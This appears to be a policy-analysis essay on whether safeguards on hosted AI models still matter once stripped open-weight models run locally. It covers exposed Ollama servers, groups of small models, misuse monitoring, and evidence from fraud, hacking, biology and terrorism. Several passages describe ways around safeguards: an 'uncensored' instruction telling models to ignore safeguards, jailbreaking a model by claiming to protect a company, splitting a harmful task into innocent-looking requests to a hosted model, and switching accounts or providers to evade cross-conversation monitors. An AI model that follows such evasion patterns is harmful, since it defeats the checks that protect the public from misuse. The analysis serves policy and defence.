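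The easiest option is a service that someone else runs without safeguards. The customer needs no hardware and little skill, and the operator can share a large server among many customers, as Z.ai does. But the customer has to trust the operator not to record everything, and the police could seize any records or run such a service themselves. These risks would also apply to customers of the black market that Saxe predicts.

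An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, proposes extending legal duties to companies that run models for others. Such duties could affect services like these, at least where the operator obeys the law, but they would not affect a model on someone's own computer.

### What the scan of exposed machines found

Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, only the computer it runs on can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that a 293-day survey by SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 machines open in this way in 130 countries. Of these, 36% were seen only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

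Most of these machines ran small models. The most common size, 8 to 14 billion parameters, appeared on 26% of machines, and 4-bit versions made up 72% of the formats. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, all well behind the frontier by then. The scan is good evidence that people run models privately on ordinary hardware, but it predates the release of GLM-5.2, so it can't show how many people now run models of that class.

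The study is much weaker evidence about misuse. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines with a standard "uncensored" instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the total, though the researchers could read only some of the instructions. According to Reuters, the potentially illicit uses they identified included hacking, fraud, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. But instructions show how someone set up a model, and are weak evidence of what people then asked it or whether the answers helped them. Some owners may only have wanted a chatbot that refuses less.

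The sample is also skewed. It misses criminals who keep their models off the public internet, and it probably includes many machines that their owners exposed by mistake and that nobody has misused.

Strangers can run models on other people's hardware. Anyone who finds an exposed machine without a password can send it requests, and the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the exposed machines had models listed as able to use tools, for example to run code. The blog HackingPassion claims that attackers sell access to such machines at half price, but it also says that Ollama exposes them by default, which SentinelLABS contradicts. SentinelLABS expects attackers to value the machines for high-volume work such as spam, phishing and disinformation, much of which small models can already do.

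## Systems built from several models

A gaming card can run only a small model, but its owner can load several small models in turn and have them work on one task. If such a group could match a frontier model, people could have frontier capability on their own machines sooner than we would expect from how far any single open-weight model lags behind the frontier. A person can also use a local model alongside a hosted one, and send the hosted model only questions that look harmless. The hosted model's provider sees those questions but sees nothing of a group that runs entirely locally, so safeguards affect the two arrangements differently.

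### What a group of local models can gain

A group of models can do better than its best member if the members fail on different problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. The best one answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but on 98.4% of them at least one model had the right answer. Someone who could always tell which answer was right would gain a lot from asking all 15.

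Models can also check each other's work and redo the steps that fail. A model may be able to check work it couldn't reliably do itself. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models judged proofs as accurately as frontier models in several cases, once researchers gave them specialised prompts.

Suppose a local model is rewriting a library's catalogue program in a newer programming language. The job takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing the job is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

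Now a second model checks each step and sends it back once if it finds a mistake. If the checker catches every error, a step fails only when the first model gets it wrong twice, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The whole job then succeeds 95% of the time. If the checker catches only half the errors, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95) and the whole job 59%.

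A stronger model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the job 82% of the time without any checker. But its user can add a checker too:

| | Weaker model (95% per step) | Stronger model (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 36% | 82% |
| Checker that catches half the errors | 59% | 90% |
| Checker that catches every error | 95% | 99.8% |

A weaker model with a perfect checker outperforms a stronger model working alone. When both have equally good checkers, the stronger model still does better, though only slightly if the checkers are perfect. A group of local models can therefore reach a given level of capability earlier than its members would individually, but this doesn't let local models catch up with hosted ones, because people can combine hosted models too.

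### Why real groups gain less

The example assumes mistakes are random, so a second attempt has the same 95% chance of success as the first. In practice, a model often fails because the step is hard for it, and then it will probably fail again. If the second attempt succeeds only half the time, even a perfect checker raises the chance of finishing the job to only 60%, instead of 95%. If no model in the group can do one of the 20 steps, the job fails however often they retry.

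Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows how much this matters. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, solved a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Bringing in Google's Gemma 7B would not have helped much with those, since the two models tended to get stuck on the same ones. (The correlation between their success rates was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.)

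Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. So groups of open-weight models may gain less from variety as the models improve.

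Shared errors are a serious problem for groups of models that vote. In the test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best model alone.

A checker that is itself a language model shares these weaknesses. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges, so adding judges would often have repeated the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the same set and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those error rates, the 20-step job succeeds 59% of the time. The checker that catches only half the errors does as well, because this model also sends back correct work, and some of it is wrong when redone.

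More attempts can't fully make up for a poor checker. If the group submits one of the accepted answers at random, its success rate can't exceed

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *t* is the share of right answers the checker accepts and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a local model solves a hard problem on 30% of attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The limit is then 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%. Ten attempts already come within a point of it, and a thousand would add almost nothing. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time does better in a single attempt.

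*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found real cases of this in programming. Some faulty programs passed the tests used to check them, and weaker models wrote more of these programs than stronger models did. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

The limit disappears if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Some tasks come with a check that is nearly this reliable. A programmer who wants faster code can time it, and a security tester can usually see whether an attempt to get into a system worked. When only a slow experiment can show whether an answer is right, the group has to rely on its models' judgement.

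### Groups against single models at equal cost

Studies often report that several models working together outperform a single model. But the group makes many more model calls, and a single model given the same budget could also make several attempts or reason for longer.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined the results of nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times. Groups scored about four percentage points lower on average than single models that had several attempts or a matched budget. In one of the nine studies, five copies of a model debated their answers. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single answer to 71.5% after the debate, but a simple vote among five independent answers scored 74.7%. The paper is a preprint by one author and covers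 few studies, though other controlled experiments support the same conclusion.

Debate between models can make their answers worse. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 49% of formal logic questions correctly before debating and 40% by the fifth round. On common-sense questions, their accuracy barely changed.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason. When one member of a group passes a message to another, the message can't contain more information about the answer than everything the sender had read. In the notation of information theory,

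*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

where *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the message. A single model with the full context therefore has at least as much to go on. In their experiments, which used questions that require several linked facts, a single model did as well as or better than groups with the same number of reasoning tokens, except when the budget was too small for any real reasoning.

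The inequality assumes that the single model makes full use of the text it is given. Models often miss details in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect groups of models to become competitive when this happens. That could apply to small local models on long tasks, but fairly short questions can't show whether it does.

Results also depend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, where team members could look into different sources at once, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single model. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single model. The single model looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The team divided this work between a researcher, a stock-checker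 and a maker, although only the maker's work was necessary.

On software engineering, teams did 2% to 15% worse than single models, but each combination had only 20 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Across the study, adding members tended to lower performance once a single model could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that weak models gain more from working together than strong ones do.

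Most of these experiments test whether dividing up the work helps. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *Diversity over Scale*, tested variety more directly. They took five open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from five companies and set them 22 machine-learning competitions. In each of 200 rounds, all five models tried to improve the best program so far. A scoring program ran the results on practice data and kept the best. The researchers also ran each model alone, along with two larger ones, and measured how much of the original program's error each removed:

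| System | Error removed, on average | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, the best small model | 27.6% | $0.41 |
| All five small models | 38.1% | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.4% | $1.90 |

The group clearly beat Llama 3.3 70B, but Qwen 3.5 9B alone also beat it on average, so the result is better evidence of progress in small models than of the benefit of groups. The group's lead over Qwen 3.5 9B could be chance, since it did better in only 13 of 20 competitions. The group also wrote five times as many programs, though it matched Qwen 3.5 9B's final result after spending 63% as much. Qwen 3.5 122B did better than the group and cost about a third more.

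The best evidence that variety helps comes from a second task in the same study, speeding up a program on a simulated chip. None of the small models working alone cut the running time by even 0.01%. Together they cut it by 8% or 11%, depending on how detailed the scorer's feedback on their mistakes was. Results on this task vary a lot, though: Qwen 3.5 122B cut the time by 30.5% with the less detailed feedback and not at all with the more detailed feedback. Both tasks also had an automatic scorer, and groups should do best when one is available.

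Groups of large open-weight models can come close to the frontier. In *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined ten such models using software that chose which ones should answer each question and sometimes merged their answers. The system averaged 72.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, which cost about twice as much. The best of the ten models scored 65.6 alone, and a plain vote among all ten scored 61.7.

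The lead over Gemini depends entirely on one benchmark, which in this version asks models to fix software bugs in a single response. The group scored 41% and Gemini 18%, but one member of the group scored nearly 41% by itself. Without that benchmark, Gemini leads by 77.6 to 76.0. The cost comparison uses the prices of companies that host the open-weight models for many customers. Someone running all ten privately would need servers rather than a gaming card.

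*The Avengers* (2025) used a similar method with ten models of about 7 billion parameters, and reported a higher average score than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 15 sets of questions. The software sent each question to the models that had done best on similar ones. This works well for exam questions, but someone attempting an unfamiliar task may have no record of which models do best on similar tasks.

For hacking, the evidence is a small test by the security blogger Noah Lebovic. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (2026), he ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, on ten security-testing scenarios. When he took the better of their two results in each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7. A full run cost $3.57 with DeepSeek's model and $129.24 with Opus.

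Picking the better result afterwards is reasonable when the tester can see which attempt worked. But the pair had twice as many tokens as Opus, and Lebovic did not compare it with two runs of the same model, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt rather than a second model. This matters little to an attacker who can run both, but more for estimates of the lag, because a user of Opus could also have tried twice.

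Low prices may help local users more than combining models does. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, run on a desktop Mac, did about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks, at about a fifteenth of the cost per completed task. At that price, a person can afford many attempts, which helps when success is easy to recognise.

### A local model alongside a hosted one

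A person can keep the overall task on a local model and ask a hosted model only about parts that look harmless. The hosted model then receives a series of ordinary requests without the plan that connects them.

Refusal training doesn't prevent misuse that combines a hosted model with other models, because the hosted model never receives a request it ought to refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe alone, so testing models one at a time understates what people can do with them together.

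This weakens the case for hosted safeguards in a way that the six-step argument doesn't cover. In that argument, the misuser waits until an open-weight model is capable enough. Someone who can get a hosted model's help with the hard parts may not have to wait as long.

The method requires someone who knows which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, and a person without expertise may not notice when they don't fit. It also fails if some part of the task is both too hard for the local model and obviously harmful on its own, so refusals on the hosted model still matter for those parts.

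A provider could try to go further and withhold harmless answers that would help someone work out a forbidden one. This has a cost for honest users, which information theory can make exact. Suppose a person's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question is *p*₀ before talking to the model and *p*₁ afterwards. One way to measure what has leaked is

leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The formula gives more weight to people who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.1% to 0.9%, although confidence grows ninefold in both cases.

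Suppose the provider guarantees that the expected leakage from any response stays below a limit, ε. An honest user can then learn at most the sum of three amounts from a response: ε, what the user would still not know after hearing the forbidden answer, and the information the response gives about permitted answers. The second amount is large when the user's question has little to do with the forbidden one, and close to zero when the forbidden answer would also answer the user's question.

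A strict limit on what people could infer about dangerous biology would affect students and researchers in neighbouring parts of biology, but it would hardly affect someone who wants help with a poem. Similarly, if a friend must not let the guest of honour work out that her surprise party is on Saturday, he can't tell her whether he is free that evening, even if she only wants to invite him to dinner. He can still talk to her about gardening.

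To hold down total leakage, a provider must also make the limit on each response stricter as people ask more questions. A thousand independent responses can leak up to 1,000ε in total.

All this applies to a provider that wants a guarantee. It would also need a list of forbidden questions and an estimate of what each user already knows, and no company has either in full. A provider that only aims to stop some misusers can accept more leakage and keep its system more useful.

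### Looking for patterns across requests

A provider can compare records across accounts to detect a harmful task that has been split into innocent-looking requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers a provider with tens of thousands of users, one of whom spreads such a task over many accounts. A monitor that judges each conversation separately can miss this, so the paper proposes one that tracks activity across conversations. Such a monitor can catch misuse without requiring the provider to withhold every harmless answer that might contribute to it.

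Providers can most easily connect requests that come from a single account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defence that tracks each user over time, but acknowledges that a determined person could evade it by changing accounts. Opening each new account takes some effort, especially if the provider checks identity or payment details, and the paper suggests stricter checks. It also cites a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The attackers had split their work into requests that looked plausible individually, but Anthropic still identified and banned the accounts.

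That case shows that a provider can sometimes connect the parts, but not how often providers fail to, because unnoticed campaigns aren't counted. Anthropic traced a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to a single group of operators, so the effort of opening accounts doesn't stop everyone.

As with refusals, false alarms are a problem because misusers are rare. If a provider has a million users and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, investigators must rule out about 1,000 innocent people. They can do this if they have enough staff and can see what the users asked, but some services that resell access to models don't store users' conversations.

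A person can also divide questions between companies, so that no company receives enough of them to see a pattern. Companies could pool their records, but they would have to share information about many innocent customers. Anthropic told other AI companies about the virology platform only after its own investigation had found something to report.

Even a provider with perfect records sees only the questions sent to it, and banning a user doesn't stop them from using a local model. As open-weight models improve, people will need hosted models for fewer parts of a task, so providers will have fewer questions to link together when looking for misuse.

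## Which harms depend on a more capable model

How soon a local model can replace a hosted one depends on the harm. Writing a scam e-mail, breaking into a company's network and building a biological weapon require different levels of capability, so safeguards on the newest hosted models matter more for some harms than for others.

### What a model adds to a search engine

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with hosted models or older tools such as search engines. An analyst names the threat, then estimates how much of the harm happens anyway and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the harm worse, assesses how hard the extra harm would be to defend against, and states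 any assumptions. The paper applied the test to earlier studies and found too little evidence to say how much open-weight models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

People who doubt that AI helps terrorists much make a similar comparison. Experts quoted in the German broadcaster DW's article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* point out that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find information about bombs or 3D-printed guns online. A model that only repeated this information would add almost no risk.

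Besides finding documents, models can combine scattered material into one plan and suggest what went wrong when a user describes a failure. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. A former commander told her that "trial and error can kill you," and interviewees said they had used AI to study failed attacks.

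A model can also encourage someone to do harm. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) quotes a lawsuit against OpenAI that calls ChatGPT the shooter's "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". This is an allegation, and encouragement is much harder to measure than technical help.

The marginal-risk test can account for all of this if researchers compare what people achieve with and without a model, but not if they only check whether each fact is online.

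Judging the safeguards on a hosted model requires a further comparison, because the person they block may also be able to use a stripped open-weight model. Let *U*(*h*) be the uplift this person would get from the hosted model without safeguards, and *U*(*o*) the uplift from the best stripped model they can run. The most that the safeguards can deny them is

*U*(*h*) − *U*(*o*)

Even when a hosted model is far more capable than an open-weight one, the extra capability may do little or nothing to help someone cause a particular harm.

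| Harm | How uplift depends on capability | What a lag of several months changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, abusive images, propaganda | Older models already give most of it | Little |
| Cyberattack | Depends on the defender's tools as well as the attacker's | A lot if defenders fix their systems in that time, otherwise little |
| Biological weapons | May rise sharply once a model can guide someone through the hardest steps | Postpones the danger until an open-weight model reaches that level |

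### Fraud, abusive images and propaganda

A scam message works if the victim believes it, and small models already write fluent messages in many languages. A more capable model can't make these messages much more fluent. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that freely available models will drive many of AI's less-than-existential risks, because they are highly effective despite being weaker than the best models.

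People already make synthetic child sexual abuse material with modified open-weight image generators, which are separate from language models. The capability of the newest language model therefore hardly matters for this harm, and refusals by Claude or ChatGPT do not affect those generators.

Existing models also give propagandists most of what they need. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* says generative AI has dramatically cut the cost of producing persuasive text, images, audio and video. Yet GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes terrorists' adoption of these tools as slow and piecemeal, with relatively limited impact. One of its examples is a branch of Islamic State that used AI-generated news bulletins to claim responsibility for attacks. If such groups aren't making full use of the models they have, a better model is unlikely to change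 much for them soon.

The evidence for all three harms is weaker than the argument makes it seem. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. So it is hard to say how much of today's fraud relies on hosted models, or how much would continue without them.

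Some fraud may also need more capable models. A model that researches each victim, keeps up a conversation for weeks and arranges the payment has to do much more than write a convincing message. The operators of the dating apps that Anthropic uncovered used Claude, although they could have used an open-weight model. They may have found Claude better at the job or more convenient. Either way, Anthropic could ban them, so safeguards on a hosted model can interrupt a fraud even when other tools would have been good enough.

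### Cyberattacks and the defender's tools

An attacker has to find a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. When defenders get a better model first, they can find and fix some flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

Suppose a new hosted model can find 50 serious flaws in a widely used program. The program's maker uses it to fix 45 of them before an open-weight model catches up. An attacker with the open-weight model then has five flaws to try against a customer who installs every update, and all 50 against one who installs none. The customer who installs every update still isn't safe, because one flaw can be enough, but the attacker has to look harder to find one.

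The lag between frontier and open-weight models therefore protects a company with a good security team more than it protects a small hospital running old software. The hospital may be vulnerable to attackers whose models are a year behind the frontier. The capability needed to attack a target like that barely changes, and safeguards on the newest hosted model stop mattering once a weaker model with its safeguards removed can do the job.

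Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey of open problems in open-weight safety, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that open-weight models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones. He therefore thinks an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. Casper predicts a shock to cybersecurity and a period of instability, though not necessarily a permanent one.

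Attackers can't always make full use of a capable model, either. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could jailbreak it. Some only had to claim that they wanted to protect a company. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in real use was not very good. He thought most attackers wanted to use AI to expand their operations massively but lacked the skill.

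Baker's remark describes the middle of 2026, before GLM-5.3. More capable models may require less skill to use. If so, the next releases could help unskilled hackers more than skilled ones, and safeguards that keep unskilled hackers away from the best hosted models would matter more than his remark suggests.

### Biological weapons and a fixed level of help

Unlike a hacker, a person trying to make a dangerous virus isn't competing with someone else's model. The biology stays the same when hosted models improve. If an open-weight model gives enough help to make the virus in 2027, it will still give enough in 2030. Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks could reduce the damage, but they take much longer to put in place than a software update.

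Once an open-weight model is capable enough to enable this harm, safeguards on hosted models do little to prevent it. Nobody knows what level of capability is necessary, or whether some open-weight models have already reached it. The level probably differs between a trained virologist and a beginner.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than showing that the models provide it. Most of the tests were on-screen questions, but making a virus also requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text.

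### The laboratory trial

The largest published experiment on this question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

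The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those released during the trial, such as GPT-5. The companies' safety classifiers were off. For the other group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries on search engines.

The five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants learned to measure tiny amounts of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The virus was harmless, and laboratories use it to carry genes into cells. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

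The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance. The result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, which was statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher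 completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks because so few people finished the harder ones. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could do such a task without AI, about 14% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be as low as 7% or as high as 26%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

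The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which hurt participants most when they were assembling DNA. Novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

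### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it does little to show that the models gave no dangerous help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

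Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had an equipped laboratory stocked with all the right materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Other features made it harder. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. They also had less time than a determined person, who could spend years on the work.

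The trial can't show how much 2026 models help novices. Hong and colleagues point to newer AI tools for biology that make far fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses that held their participants back. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

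The trial may be a better guide to current open-weight models than to current hosted ones. Open-weight models generally lag hosted ones by less than a year, so they should have reached the level of mid-2025 hosted models by summer 2026. The lag in biology could be different, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best hosted model on practical laboratory knowledge in August 2025. If open-weight models have caught up in biology too, a novice today can probably get about as much help from an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards as the trial's participants got from hosted models. In that case, the safeguards on the newest hosted models restrict access only to whatever extra help has become possible since the trial.

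### Which tools attackers have used

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) had counted more than 30 public cases in which someone used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. A link to a death doesn't mean that the AI caused it, since many of the attackers might have gone ahead without any AI. The organisation's totals don't separate hosted tools from local ones, but reports of individual cases often name the tool:

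| Case | Reported tool |
|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb, Las Vegas | ChatGPT |
| School stabbing, Pirkkala, Finland | ChatGPT |
| Shooting, Tumbler Ridge, Canada | ChatGPT |
| Shooting, Florida State University | ChatGPT (alleged) |
| Fertility clinic bombing, Palm Springs | A chatbot, not named |
| Knife attack on police, Tira, Israel | A chatbot, not named |
| Rocket guidance software, Houthi movement, Yemen | Claude Code |
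| Boko Haram operations, Nigeria | "Major frontier systems" |

The Florida case comes from the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI. Varga describes the other attacks by individuals, and Juelich describes the two armed groups. At least five of the eight cases involved hosted tools, and none of the reports mentions a local model. These are a few well-publicised cases, so they can't show the true proportions of hosted and local use.

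Several of the attackers needed little from the model. A blog post by dexteringram, *the handler was the app*, retells an episode from Juelich's study, which drew on her 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. Trenches around Nigerian army bases were stopping the group's motorcyclists. A commander who had seen a motorcycle jump in a film asked a chatbot how his men could do the same. They modified the bikes, practised and took a base.

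A question about jumping a ditch on a motorcycle looks harmless, so refusal training would rarely stop it. Answering it also doesn't take a frontier model. The fighters told Juelich they had been using AI since 2023. Today's open-weight models are far more capable than any model available then, so a group that learned to run one could probably get the same help locally. The account depends on the memories of former fighters, who may have exaggerated what the AI contributed.

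Clear cases of open-weight misuse are easier to find in cybercrime. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported on malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to government officials. The malware used a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 to generate the commands it ran on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The model can run on a gaming graphics card, but the attackers accessed it through Hugging Face's servers, so a company could in principle have detected and blocked the requests.

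A month later the security company ESET described PromptLock, ransomware that used a local copy of the smaller gpt-oss model to write its code. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University rather than a criminal's tool, but it shows that criminals could build such a program.

The evidence of local use is weaker still for terrorism. It includes the Islamic State supporter's chat-room boast about an "uncensored" model. Casper also mentions an attack in India whose planners consulted models about making poisons such as ricin, but he doesn't identify the models.

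### Why local misuse is undercounted

Conversations with a hosted model leave records with the provider. OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, according to the reporting and lawsuits that Varga cites. Staff reportedly recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the threat was not imminent. It closed the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI's decision became public because the company had a record to disclose. With a local model, the conversations would have existed only on the shooter's computer.

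Even when the police seize a computer, they may not look for a local model or be able to recover what its owner asked it. Users can turn off or delete the chat history. Misuse reports from companies such as Anthropic cover only their own models.

Public cases also lag behind events, because an attack may reach the courts a year or more after the attacker first asked a chatbot for advice. Many cases known by mid-2026 therefore involve tools people used in 2024 and 2025, before open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 existed. DW cites an analysis by the publication Militant Wire that found a notable rise during 2025 in incidents where extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks.

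Hosted tools would dominate the list even if every case became public, because far more people use them. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Attackers who pick up the same tools as everyone else will mostly use ChatGPT, so the list isn't evidence that hosted models are more useful to them. Still, many people who planned violence hadn't moved to a local model, although models with their safeguards removed were free to download.

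The size of the undercount is unknown because the records are missing. Varga argues that AI conversations are a blind spot for counter-terrorism, and he has a commercial interest in the problem because he runs a company that developed a system for monitoring them. His evidence on Tumbler Ridge, however, comes from reporting and court documents that others can check.

### Predictions about the first major case

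In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a much larger attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical. The study ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors expect it to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted frontier model with poor safeguards. He says the trends suggest credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but gives no date for a major event. He is more confident about hacking, where recent models have demonstrated their abilities, than about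 biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident so far.

The prediction covers every kind of model except well-guarded hosted ones, so it is less specific than it sounds. But a first major attack through a hosted model with strong safeguards would count against Casper's view that a full set of safeguards makes a model very secure against consistent misuse. If the attack came through a stripped model instead, hosted models' safeguards might have worked as intended without preventing it.

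Most known cases don't test the prediction, because they involve guns, knives and ordinary explosives. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. The plans included bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. Companies have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biology and hacking, so a developer with good safeguards in those areas may still offer little protection against a conventional bombing.

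Casper also helped write the survey on open-weight models and the *International AI Safety Report*, and Juelich is a co-author of the Belfer study, so these sources aren't fully independent when they agree about the danger of open-weight models. Whether the prediction comes true will also depend on how terrorism is defined. If a criminal gang used a stripped model to cause $1 billion in damage purely for money, the attack might not count as terrorism, even though it would be the kind of harm that hosted safeguards had failed to prevent.

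## Friction: who is stopped by added cost and effort

Many people whom ChatGPT refuses won't download a stripped model instead. They may have asked on impulse and soon lost interest. They may not know that stripped models exist, or may not want to bother installing one. Defenders of hosted safeguards argue that a refusal ends the attempt for these people. On this view, the six-step argument shows only that a blocked person can still get help, not that most blocked people will.

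There is little direct evidence on what people do after a chatbot refuses them. The closest evidence comes from older studies of suicide and crime, in which researchers checked whether people switched methods after governments and companies made one harder to use.

### The change in Britain's gas supply

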